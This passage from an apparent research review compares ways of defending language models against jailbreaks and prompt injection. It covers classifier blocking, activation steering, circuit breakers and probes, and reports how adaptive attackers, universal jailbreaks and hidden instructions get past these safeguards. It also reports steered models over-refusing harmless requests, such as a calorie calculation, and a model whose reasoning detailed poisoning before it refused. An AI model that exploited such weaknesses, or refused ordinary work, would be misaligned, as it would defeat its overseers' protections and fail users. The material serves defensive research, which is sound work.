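Rewriting matched blocking on attacks, so it must have worked on almost all the answers that the probe caught. Its advantage for harmless users was tiny. The difference between 12.4% and 12.0% is a single prompt if the team used all 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. Refusal counts don't measure whether the rewritten answers were more useful than a refusal in other ways.

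Rewriting has the same purpose as projection, but it changes text rather than activations. It needs a model that can do the rewriting. Guan and colleagues found that rewriting worked well on this model, but that its success varied more between models than blocking's did.

Strengthening the steering after an alarm worked less well than blocking. In this test, the model already used Flow, a learned steering method, and an alarm made the system increase Flow's strength and write the answer again. Blocking cut attack success on the model with Flow from 63.9% to 5.6% after the harmless training, and from 15.7% to 3.8% before it. Increasing Flow's strength gave no consistent benefit, and at some thresholds it made attacks more successful.

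None of the attackers in these tests adapted to the defence. Some training runs used only one random seed, so the tests don't show how much those results would vary with repeated training.

Doing nothing can also be better than a poor response. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of alarms for robots, tested several monitors with two kinds of intervention. Changing the intervention could improve the outcome even when the alarm stayed the same. But in the two main test conditions, no monitor clearly outperformed never intervening, whichever intervention it triggered. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimize the downsides of intervening, five of the eight combinations of monitor and intervention had thresholds so high that no alarm sounded on new data. These results don't carry over directly to chatbots, because a robot that stops halfway through a task can fail at something it would have completed,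 whereas a chatbot's refusal usually does little harm.

### BarrierSteer's missing comparison

In the BarrierSteer experiments, Tran and colleagues also kept the same detector, their learned barrier, but replaced the computed correction with a fixed one. When the barrier was triggered, one version added a vector pointing from the average unsafe state to the average safe state, and the other removed the activation's component along a fixed direction. Attack success was substantially higher with both versions than with the full method.

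Because the trigger was the same, the difference must come from what happened after it fired. Tran and colleagues conclude that much of BarrierSteer's benefit comes from choosing the direction and size of each correction, and the experiment supports this. In the formula, f is lower for the computed correction than for the fixed ones.

The main experiments don't include a system that simply refuses when the barrier fires, so they can't show whether steering works better than blocking. On Gemma-2-9B, BarrierSteer reduced the success rate of familiar attacks to zero. This required the barrier to fire on every attack that would otherwise have succeeded, so refusing whenever it fired would also have reduced the rate to zero. The attack adapted to the defence still succeeded 53% of the time, for reasons that remain unclear. Blocking would have done better if the barrier fired but the correction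 was too weak, though it would also have failed if the barrier didn't fire.

An arm that refused whenever the barrier fired would also have shown how much steering helps users who send harmless prompts. BarrierSteer raised Gemma's refusals of harmless prompts from 28% to only 32%, but we can't tell from that how often the barrier fired on them. If it fired on half of them, blocking would have refused at least half, and steering would have spared many users a pointless refusal. The benefit would have been small if the barrier fired on only one in twenty.

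### Why a good detector can make a poor steering direction

Steering often fails because the direction that best reveals a behaviour isn't the one that produces it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. Gemma 2-2B often makes up answers to these questions, yet from its fifth layer onwards, a linear probe could distinguish them from questions about real things without error.

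The researchers then tried to use that knowledge to make the model admit ignorance. They built a direction from the two groups' average activations, which is the usual way to build a harm direction. This direction also separated the groups perfectly, but pushing the model along it made fabrication more common. A second detecting direction, built from the model's output weights for cautious and confident opening words, reduced fabrication from about 70% to about 40%.

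That second direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction that made the model refuse, an angle of about 83°. A push of length 1 along it therefore moves the activation 0.12 along the refusal direction and 0.99 at right angles to it. Moving the activation one unit towards refusal this way would take a push of length 8.3. Across four models, the cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20.

Turning the detecting direction 15° towards the refusal direction raised refusals from 13% to 60% on plausible-sounding invented facts, such as a treaty that never existed. The false-positive rate on real questions was 1.8%, or one question in 55.

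Sometimes a single direction can be used both to detect a behaviour and to change it. Gemma normally puts its JSON, a format for structured data, inside a pair of formatting marks. Galeone and colleagues found one direction that they could use to distinguish marked from unmarked output and to remove the marks every time, with a change of 0.6% of the activation's length. But they also found that the angle between separately built directions doesn't predict which behaviours will respond to steering. Many different directions can detect the same thing, and two that both detect it perfectly can be almost at right angles.

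Safety behaviours show the same gap. Bosco and Srinivasan found that their probe's direction detected harm well but did not control refusal, so they had to steer with the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations. This difference produced refusals when they took it from the output that a layer had just computed. When they took it from the running sum of all the layers so far, it made the text incoherent at normal strengths, even though harm was easy to detect there too. An automated judge scored 100% of the attacks on one defence that used the running sum as successful, but only about one answer in ten was coherent.

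Guan and colleagues also had more success detecting harmful answers than preventing them by steering. Their probes detected harmful answers from Qwen2.5-32B with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98. But when they steered three smaller models along directions found by probes, one jailbreak's average success rate only fell from 41.1% to 40.9%. Chen and colleagues similarly found that a more accurate classifier steered worse in their experiments with the Safety Polytope.

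*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), which studies hidden instructions in documents, describes a direction that separated attacks cleanly, but steering along it left their success rate at about 30%. Russinovich suggests that the direction records the outcome of the model's decision without causing it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns more generally that a model's activations can contain a readable signal that has no influence on its output. Some readable signals do influence output, though. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) found that directions for empathy gave at most partial control, and contrasts them with a direction for sentiment that does control behaviour.

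Accuracy on labelled examples can't show whether a direction is suitable for projection. Russinovich required each candidate direction to make the model follow fewer hidden instructions when subtracted and more when added. Most candidates failed these tests.

Using the wrong direction can also hide the problem. Projection lowers the detector's score whether or not behaviour changes, so the model may still write the same harmful answer, and a later check that uses the same score will miss it.

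### Probes against rerouting

Circuit breakers act without a detection threshold, so comparing them with a probe tests whether this is an advantage. Zou and colleagues made this comparison using the same two datasets for both methods. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network to tell activations on harmful text from those on harmless text, using the 16th layer of Mistral-7B and the last layer of Llama-3-8B. If either probe flagged any token of an answer, the system stopped and returned a refusal. They set the thresholds so that each probe refused about as many harmless WildChat prompts as the model with circuit breakers did.

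| Attack success (%) | Mistral: linear | Neural | Rerouting | Llama-3: linear | Neural | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.6 | 12.5 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 7.4 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreaks written by a model | 27.5 | 26.2 | 17.5 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Text found by automated search | 18.0 | 14.6 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
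| Direct changes to the input's numbers | 16.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 16.8 | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| Published average | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Harmless WildChat prompts refused | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Rerouting had the lowest average on both models, but the neural probe did better than rerouting in two of the Mistral tests, by 1.6 points on jailbreaks written by people and 2.7 points on direct changes to the input. The published average for the linear probe on Mistral is 19.0%, but its five results average 17.2%. The ranking is the same with either figure.

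On Mistral, the probes came close to matching rerouting. The five tests averaged about 80% without either defence, and the neural probe achieved roughly 95% of the reduction that rerouting did. On Llama-3 it achieved about 87% of rerouting's reduction, but left a rate more than twice as high, at 6.8% compared with 3.1%. Surprisingly, the probes fell furthest behind, in relative terms, on harmful requests with no jailbreak. Rerouting seems to distinguish harmful from harmless text better, so its advantage was not only in resisting clever attacks.

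The result is less certain for two reasons. The attackers did not know about the probes or optimize against them, which Zou and colleagues acknowledge is a weaker test. The refusal rates also match only on WildChat. Nobody appears to have run these probes on the harmless prompts resembling jailbreaks that the released Llama-3 circuit breaker often failed to answer. The probes might have looked better in a comparison that included those prompts.

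### Roger's failed prediction

Fabien Roger, a safety researcher who had given feedback on the circuit-breaker paper, publicly criticized its first version and put a 70% probability on a well-made probe matching or beating circuit breakers, given the same data. After Zou and colleagues released their code and the probe results, Roger spent a day running experiments with the code and conceded that the prediction was wrong.

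Roger judged the linear probe a fair baseline because Zou and colleagues had chosen its layer carefully, applied it to the answer's tokens and used the highest score instead of the average. The probe was accidentally trained on less data than the rerouted model, but Roger thought this made little difference. Roger also didn't think the attacks favoured the probe, since they targeted neither the probe nor whatever part of the rerouted model detects harm.

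Roger's second prediction, that rerouting would be much weaker against attack text placed before a request than after it, also failed. In a test on 50 prompts, attacks that directly altered the input's numbers succeeded 56% of the time when placed before the request and 50% when placed after it, rates too close to tell apart. Both were far above the 9.6% that Zou and colleagues reported for this kind of attack. Roger traced the discrepancy to the automated judge, whose verdicts Zou and colleagues had checked by hand.

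In the replication, Roger also found that the protected Llama-3 usually refused harmful requests outright. It much less often started a harmful answer and then broke off, as the model in the paper's opening illustration does. Rerouting had in effect turned the model into a good classifier of harmful prompts. If so, much of rerouting's measured success came from behaviour that a user can't distinguish from blocking.

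Roger still expected probes to match rerouting if someone worked as hard on them as Zou and colleagues had on rerouting, trying different datasets, layers, losses and nonlinear designs. Roger argued that it would be surprising if training a model on an indirect goal, such as moving its activations, worked better than training a classifier directly. If both worked equally well, Roger would choose the classifier as cleaner and easier to control. The later work at Anthropic shows that better training losses and ways of combining scores improve probes, but it doesn't compare probes with rerouting, so Roger's expectation remains untested.

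Another participant in the discussion suspected that rerouting won because it had more adjustable numbers. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097, and the neural probe has about 264,000. Rank-16 adapters for just one square weight matrix in each of the 21 layers that Zou and colleagues modified would have 2.75 million. As a fairer test, the participant proposed training the same adapters with a classifier attached, replacing the rerouting loss with a classification loss and keeping the loss that holds harmless activations in place.

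Roger quickly tried a classifier with adapters and got worse results than with the linear probe, probably because of overfitting. Even a simple probe can classify the training examples almost perfectly, so the adapters' extra flexibility may just help the classifier memorize them. But Roger left out the loss that keeps harmless activations from changing, which might prevent overfitting. It is therefore unclear whether rerouting does better because it changes the activations or because its training limits what the model can learn.

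### When stopping hurts the person it protects

In the cases so far, a correct alarm has deprived nobody of anything of value, because the person refused had asked for something harmful. In indirect prompt injection, however, an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page, and an AI agent reads it while working for an innocent user. The user still wants the task done, and the task may require information from the email that contains the attack.

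Russinovich compared blocking and steering in this setting. The steering method, CounterSteer, subtracts a fixed vector from the activations of every token that an agent's tools return, but does not change the activations of the user's words. It is always on and has no detector. The blocking methods are text classifiers that read the tools' output and remove what they flag. The table shows how often the 180 attacks succeeded, how much of each agent's ability on ordinary tasks remained, and how well one agent did the user's task during an attack.

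| Defence | gpt-oss-20b: attack success | Ordinary ability kept | Usefulness under attack | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Ordinary ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% | 55.1% | 10.0% | 100% |
| PromptGuard-2 filter | 20.5% | 100% | 31.1% | 5.6% | 100% |
| DeBERTa filter | 3.4% | 47.2% | 16.7% | 4.4% | 92.3% |
| PIGuard filter | 1.1% | 58.2% | 10.6% | 0.6% | 92.3% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% | 71.6% | 5.0% | 100% |

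On gpt-oss-20b, the two strictest filters stopped more attacks than CounterSteer but removed around half of the agent's ordinary ability. PromptGuard-2 raised no false alarms on ordinary tasks, yet it made the agent less useful under attack than having no defence, because it deleted the data the user needed along with the poisoned message. Steering with CounterSteer let the agent read the message without obeying it, and the agent did more of the user's work than it had without a defence.

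These filters and CounterSteer use different detectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each responds to an alarm. Russinovich also fitted the steering to each model, whereas the filters were general-purpose products. CounterSteer lowered gpt-oss-20b's score on a test of following instructions by 15.2 points when the task itself appeared inside the steered text. Random vectors of the same size did at least as much harm to ordinary tasks, which suggests that much of the harm comes simply from disturbing the activations.

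AGRI, a gated alternative, illustrates the formula's second term. When its probe detects an injection, AGRI inserts a warning into the model's reasoning. On gpt-oss-20b, this cut attack success to 6.2%, below CounterSteer's rate, but the agent kept only 78% of its ordinary ability. Under stronger attack, Russinovich also saw cases in which the model carried out the attacker's instruction even after the probe detected the injection and AGRI inserted the warning.

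The ranking changed on Llama-3.1-8B. PIGuard stopped nearly every attack and reduced the agent's ordinary ability by less than a tenth, so it is a strong choice for an operator who cares most about security. But this agent could complete only 13 to 15 of the 56 ordinary tasks even without a defence, which left little useful work for false alarms to interrupt. On three more capable models, PIGuard reduced the agents' ordinary ability by 37% to 42%, while CounterSteer reduced it by at most about 9%.

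## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of the attackers in these comparisons knew nothing about the defences they faced. A real attacker can study a defence and adapt to it, and this may change which defence looks better. In the BarrierSteer experiments on Gemma-2-9B, for example, SaP let through fewer fixed attacks than circuit breakers did, but more adaptive ones.

A fixed set of attacks also overstates the robustness of any defence it wasn't designed to beat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an extreme example. OpenAI had attacker models write jailbreaks aimed at its earlier models, then ran the prompts on those models and on the new one. GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. Astra probably is more robust, since half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. But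 part of the gap exists because nobody wrote these prompts to beat Astra.

Few defences withstand attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, including circuit breakers and several text filters. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. These results don't show which strategy is better, because the researchers mostly kept each defence's original benchmark and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to beat that defence. They warn that the rates are not necessarily comparable.

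### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison gives the attacker equal knowledge of both defences, which means knowing the classifier and its threshold for blocking, and the safe set and the size of the correction for projection. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know the design, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret gets out. Secrecy can still affect test results. Against one detector of hidden instructions, Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. A study that tested two identical copies of this detector, one under each condition, would therefore show a 19-point difference between them.

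OpenAI's tests of its biology safeguards are one example of giving testers full knowledge of a defence. The company gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, unreleased prototypes, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some safeguards so that the institute could examine the others separately.

Equal effort is harder to arrange because nobody has a good unit for it. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries and hours, while OpenAI reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks on the GPT-5.6 models. But a large amount of computation doesn't guarantee a strong attack. On a selection of defences and scenarios, an automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in their attack competition collectively succeeded every time. That comparison is also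 uneven, because the competition had more than 500 participants.

A comparison should also set both defences to the same false-positive rate, because either can stop more attacks by intervening more often. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks looked so ordinary that a filter could catch them only by flagging many more harmless texts. It therefore isn't enough to match the rates on everyday chats alone, as Zou and colleagues did.

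The judge has to recognize incoherent text, or it will count some of projection's successes as failures. Automated judges can also be manipulated, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. OpenAI avoided much of this problem by measuring whether the attacked model could still complete tasks. It took the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found for GPT-5.6 Sol and ran it on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With blocking on, the jailbroken model completed 10.0%, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. A model that produces gibberish can't complete the tasks, so the same measure would work for steering and circuit breakers.

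### What the detector misses

Blocking and projection systems both act only on states that their detector scores as unsafe. If the two share a detector and a threshold, an attack that keeps every score below the threshold defeats both.

Projection can also fail after the detector fires, which is why blocking did better in the earlier formula. That formula averaged over many requests, but the same reasoning applies to each attack separately, so it also holds when the attacker searches for the worst case.

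Rerouting and always-on steering have no detection threshold for an attacker to stay under, but some attacks still get past them. Multi-turn conversations, for example, often defeated circuit breakers. These methods may fail on different attacks than a classifier does, which would make it more useful to combine them.

A better detector helps both strategies miss fewer attacks. However, only blocking is certain to stop the answer each time the detector catches an additional attack, because Tramèr's theorem about repair doesn't cover reworded requests.

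### What an attacker learns from a failed attempt

An attacker who gets a refusal knows the attempt failed. After projection, the attacker gets an answer that may be vague, wrong or harmless, and can't easily tell whether the defence intervened or the model lacked the information. An attacker without the training to judge a chemistry answer might not notice the failure.

An altered answer can reveal more to an attacker than a refusal does. Two refusals look the same, but an expert can often tell which of two poor answers came closer to being useful. Whether attackers learn more from refusals or altered answers probably depends on how well they can judge the answers.

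There seems to be no direct evidence that it matters whether attackers see refusals or altered answers. A proper test would put the same detector behind two systems and give equally skilled attackers refusals from one and altered answers from the other. The indirect evidence is mixed. OpenAI says that testers who could see blocking decisions at different stages could look for weaknesses far more systematically than ordinary users. But Nasr and colleagues found that people broke every defence they attacked even with limited information and feedback, so a less clear signal may slow attackers down without stopping them.

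*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic planned to secretly steer Fable 5 but dropped the plan within 48 hours. Carrying it out might have shown whether hidden steering is harder to get around.

### Holding the weights or using a hosted model

People who download a model's weights can leave out an external classifier or a run-time cap, and O'Brien and colleagues found that further training can undo rerouting. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that the developer can't fix a weakness in copies that other people already have. Davies (2025) estimates in *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

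Removing dangerous material from the training data is a more basic defence than either strategy, but it may also not last. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that removing such data worked well in open protein models but was "not necessarily durable" against further training. Choosing between projection and blocking therefore makes little difference against a determined attacker who has the model's weights.

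On a hosted model, the operator can log every attempt, ban accounts and update the defence after each discovery. OpenAI may monitor a suspicious account more closely, apply stricter blocking or, in serious cases, ban it. It also trained GPT-6 Astra to use a more cautious refusal boundary, which OpenAI can switch on for accounts it considers risky.

Logging makes repeated attempts dangerous for the attacker. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of making 20 attempts without raising one is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. An attacker can spread the attempts over several accounts, which makes the pattern harder to see. OpenAI expects serious misuse to take many steps, so it worries less about one harmful answer getting past the defence than about a universal jailbreak, which would spare the attacker from finding a new way past it at each step.

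Gated projection can raise the same alarms as blocking if the operator records each correction. Rerouting and always-on steering raise no alarms, so an operator who uses them needs a separate detector to find people probing the model.

Blocking is also easier to update. After a new attack, the operator can retrain an external classifier without changing the model. With projection, the operator also has to check that the corrections still work, and with rerouting, any update changes the weights the model uses for every answer.

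### When two layers miss the same attacks

An operator can use both strategies, and the benefit depends on whether they miss different attacks. Suppose each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of attacks get past both. But if the second defence misses 60% of what the first misses, 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% get past both.

Testing each defence separately wouldn't reveal this difference. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first defence misses 100. In the second case, the other defence misses 60 of those 100 and 40 of the remaining 900, so it still misses 100 in total. An attacker making random attempts would need about 17 on average to get past both, compared with 100 if the misses were independent.

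OpenAI's figures for the system that monitors GPT-5.6 suggest that this overlap can be large. The system checks both prompts and answers, and OpenAI tested it on difficult examples of risky use. The table shows the shares it missed, calculated from the shares it caught.

| Subject | Missed in prompts | Missed in answers | Missed by both if independent | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
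| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

OpenAI doesn't define "overall". If it means that at least one of the checks caught the example, the answer check missed about 42% of the biology examples that the prompt check had missed, and 77% of the cybersecurity ones. This reading would explain why the system caught more overall than either check did alone. A large overlap in what the checks miss is unsurprising because they belong to the same monitoring system.

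Detectors that work in different ways may be less likely to miss the same attacks, as the weaker correlation between Anthropic's probe and its text classifier suggests. However, Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly the detectors ranked all the attacks, which doesn't show how often both missed the same one. OpenAI trains its models to refuse biology requests and also uses separate classifiers, hoping that the two will fail on different requests, but it doesn't report how well this works.

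Nobody seems to have measured how often projection and blocking fail on the same attacks. If both use the same detector, both fail on every attack it misses, so combining them doesn't help against those attacks. Combining rerouting with a separately trained text classifier is more promising, because rerouting changes the model's internal states while the classifier checks its text. An adaptive attacker will still look for attacks that get past both. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of several detectors, though they still consider detectors useful against less sophisticated attackers.

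### How long experts need to break successive systems

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, though they were taking much longer to find for some systems. In tests on biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading system and more than 7 hours to break another released six months later. The first had a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new jailbreak.

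The institute attributes the progress to better safety training, real-time monitoring such as Constitutional Classifiers, and faster fixes for the jailbreaks that testers find. More capable models were not much safer by default. In data from a public attack competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Protection also varied by subject. Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content.

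These figures mostly describe blocking combined with safety training. No independent tester seems to have published a comparable figure for a hosted model that relies on projection.

Results from 2026 don't show a steady increase in the time needed. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

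In every round of testing GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the reported ones before launch, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. An outsider would probably need longer, because the institute's testers could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and live classifier decisions. These times can't be compared directly with the 7 hours for biology, because the testers' access and the subject were different.

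Some later tests found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK institute and other organizations had tested Fable 5 for thousands of hours before its release and found none (Quartz, 2026). Four private testing companies found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, which required the jailbroken model to keep its ability to do relevant tasks. But OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and it added safeguards against them.

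There is less independent evidence for some newer models. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is a narrower claim than finding no universal jailbreak. The UK institute didn't test that generation before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Hours of expert work may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate more of the search. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, the difficulty of breaking the next system depends more on computing time and on how many attempts the operator allows.

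## Mistakes, and who can see them

Most people who use a chat assistant aren't attacking it, so a defence makes many of its mistakes on harmless requests. A blocking system can refuse a harmless request or let a harmful answer through. Projection can make both mistakes, as well as others that are harder to spot.

| Mistake | Blocking | Projection | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a harmful answer | Yes | Yes | The harmful answer |
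| Refuses a harmless request | Yes | Yes, if it steers towards refusal | A refusal |
| Makes a harmless answer worse | Only if a weaker model takes over | Yes | An ordinary-looking answer |
| Weakens reasoning | Only if a weaker model takes over | Yes | Perhaps a wrong answer |
| Breaks the text | Only by cutting it short | Yes | Gibberish |
| Leaves a harmful answer partly intact | Yes, if it stops the answer late | Yes | Part of the harmful content |
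| Weakens refusal of other requests | No | Yes | Nothing unusual |

### Base rates and a break-even point

Suppose an assistant handles 10 million exchanges and its classifier flags and stops 5,000 of them, or 0.05%, the rate Anthropic measured for its final system. If 100 exchanges are harmful and the classifier catches 95 of those, the other 4,905 flags are mistakes. Only 1.9% of the flags are right, even though the classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and stops fewer than one in 2,000 harmless ones. If 1,000 exchanges were harmful and it caught 950, 19% of the flags would be right. Readers can't tell from Anthropic's published rate alone which case is closer to the truth.

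Now suppose a projection defence alters 2% of the harmless exchanges, or about 200,000. If a needless refusal costs the user 1 unit and a needless change costs c, projection does less damage to harmless users when

200,000 × c < 4,905

which means that c must be below about 0.025, or one fortieth of a refusal. Projection would also break even if one altered answer in 40 became useless and the other 39 stayed as good as before.

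Some corrections reduce performance far more than that. BarrierSteer, for example, lowered Qwen2-1.5B's GSM8K score by almost half. Even if it altered every answer, the average loss was about half the loss from refusing every problem.

The break-even point also leaves out the harmful exchanges. If steering fails on 10% of the 95 that the detector catches, 9.5 more harmful answers get through than with blocking. Even if the changes to harmless answers didn't make them worse, projection would then avoid 4,905 needless refusals, or about 516 for each extra harmful answer it let through. An operator guarding against biological weapons would probably accept 516 needless refusals to stop one dangerous answer, but an operator guarding against rude language probably wouldn't.

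Published scores allow a rough estimate of how much handing a task over to a weaker model lowers the chance of success. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights, but Fable has extra classifiers. Anthropic reports that Mythos scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding and command-line work, and that Fable scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of its trials handed over to Claude Opus 4.8. If the handovers caused the whole gap, each lowered the chance of success by an average of 3.7 / 0.209 = 17.7 percentage points. Refusing those trials would have lowered it by about 88 points, or about five times as much, if the trials were of average difficulty. The Mythos score comes from only 445 trials, so chance could explain much of the gap.

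### Harmless steering can weaken refusal

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as making them follow a format. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two such changes on three small open models. The first made the models more willing to answer, using a vector built from harmless instructions paired with refusing and complying replies. The second made them write JSON by clamping the activation's component along the JSON direction to a fixed value, its average on prompts that ask for JSON.

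Both changes worked as intended. The compliance vector cut refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1% on Gemma-7B, and JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% on Llama-2-7B. But the models also answered more harmful requests, even without a jailbreak. With the compliance vector, the rate of harmful answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 2% to 38.5%. With JSON steering, which has nothing to do with safety, the rate of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B rose from 0% to 11.5%.

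Jailbreaks became more effective too. One automated attack succeeded 77% of the time on the original Llama-2, 88.75% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering. The attackers only sent prompts and read the answers, and could not see or control the steering.

Xiong and colleagues trace much of the effect to the first few words. When they compared the next-token probabilities of the steered and original models, the largest differences came at the start of the response, where a safety-trained model normally begins to refuse. Once the model has opened with a bracket or a cheerful agreement, it is most likely to go on to answer.

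They also offer a geometric explanation. If w is a harm direction, adding αv to an activation changes its harm score by α(w·v), regardless of v's intended purpose. Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold is 2, as in the earlier half-space example, and a formatting vector is v = (0.6, −0.8). The dot product w·v is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. A harmful state at (1, 3) scores 3, above the threshold. Adding 4v lowers its score from 3 to 1.88, so the state now counts as safe. A probe that reads activations after steering would make the same mistake, so an operator who adds a steering vector may also have to reset the probe's threshold.

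As evidence, Xiong and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of the activations, where about 60% of the steered harmful prompts crossed into the harmless region. Such maps distort distances, so they are weaker evidence than the change in the models' answers.

A preliminary fix reduced the damage by including harmful prompts in the data used to build the vector. Xiong and colleagues also advise developers to attack the steered model before releasing it and test again whenever the vector, its strength or the layers change. That advice applies equally to projection, because correcting for one kind of harm can shift a model's response to another.

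### Better gates and several harms at once

A gate limits such damage by leaving most requests alone, if it recognizes them. In *Detecting What Queries Seek*, Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026) compared four steering defences on Gemma3-4B. Jailbreak Antidote steers every prompt, while the other three, including the team's own FGAS, have gates.

| Defence | Jailbreaks stopped | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K |
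|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 97.2% | 84.7% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 89.6% | 95.2% | 16.7% |
| CAST | 98.6% | 95.6% | 24.7% |
| SCANS | 80.6% | 78.4% | 84.7% |
| FGAS | 97.4% | 96.4% | 84.3% |

CAST and FGAS stopped almost the same share of jailbreaks, but CAST removed most of the model's ability to solve school mathematics problems. In one example, the model refused to work out how many grams of chips fit into a daily calorie target, on the grounds that the question concerned food that could cause harm. With CAST, the model still answered nearly all the harmless XSTest prompts, so an operator who checked only for over-refusal there would have concluded that the gate worked well. SCANS had the opposite problem. It did not affect mathematics, but on another model, Qwen3-8B, it cut the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered from 95.2% to 42.0%.

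FGAS differs mainly in its gate's input. Most gates use the running sum of all the layers so far, which mixes information from many earlier tokens. FGAS uses what one layer's feed-forward block adds to that sum. Researchers think these blocks store much of a model's knowledge, so Luo and colleagues expected the blocks' output to reflect what a request is about more than its phrasing. FGAS averages this output over the prompt and steers if the average resembles typical harmful prompts sufficiently more than harmless ones.

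FGAS lowered the average of four usefulness scores by about two points on all three models tested. The tests used existing jailbreaks, not ones adapted to the gate. The gate takes a plain average over the prompt, which could also be a weakness, since Google's probes that used plain averages missed most attacks in very long prompts.

A request can also involve several harms, such as stealing someone's private data to commit fraud, and steering against one may leave the other. CAM-Steer, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, propose for this case, has a safety direction for each of seven categories. It gives each category a risk score from 0 to 1, combines the directions according to these scores, and rotates the activation towards the result without changing its length. With risk scores w_k and maximum angles φ_k, the rotation is

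θ = (highest w_k) × (Σ w_k φ_k / Σ w_k)

If fraud scores 0.8 with a maximum angle of 30°, and privacy scores 0.2 with a maximum angle of 10°, the weighted average is 26° and the rotation is 0.8 × 26° = 20.8°. If fraud alone scored 0.1, the rotation would be 3°. A borderline false alarm therefore causes only a small change, as with a cap.

CAM-Steer raised the share of harmful prompts that Llama-3.1-8B handled safely from 72.4% to 92.7%. The best of the nine other steering methods reached 87.1%, and CAST lowered the share to 69.1%. On prompts with four kinds of harm, K-Steering lowered Qwen3-8B's share from 83.5% to 76.0%. Steering meant to make a model safer can therefore make it less safe, which can't happen if the same detector triggers a refusal instead.

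### Harm that remains in the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before the final answer, and a defence can remove harmful material from the answer but leave it in the reasoning. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, scored both parts for 15 models on about 41,000 prompts each. They call it a leak when harmful reasoning comes before a safe answer. In one example, a user asked how to poison someone's food. In its answer, the model refused and advised contacting emergency services, but its reasoning had already covered doses and ways of avoiding detection.

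In every model, the reasoning was more harmful on average than the answer. The largest average gap was only 0.03 on a five-point scale because most exchanges contained nothing serious. The danger comes from a small number of bad cases. These cases matter when users can read the reasoning or when a program passes it to other tools, and a filter that checks only the answer would miss them.

Li and colleagues then steered three open models as the models wrote both parts, using a separate direction for each of 20 safety principles. In the model with the best balance of safety and ability, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, steering reduced the number of unsafe results by an average of 40.8%. The model kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on three ability tests. This is a useful reduction with little loss of accuracy, but about three fifths of the unsafe results remained.

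### Training a model to give the nearest safe answer

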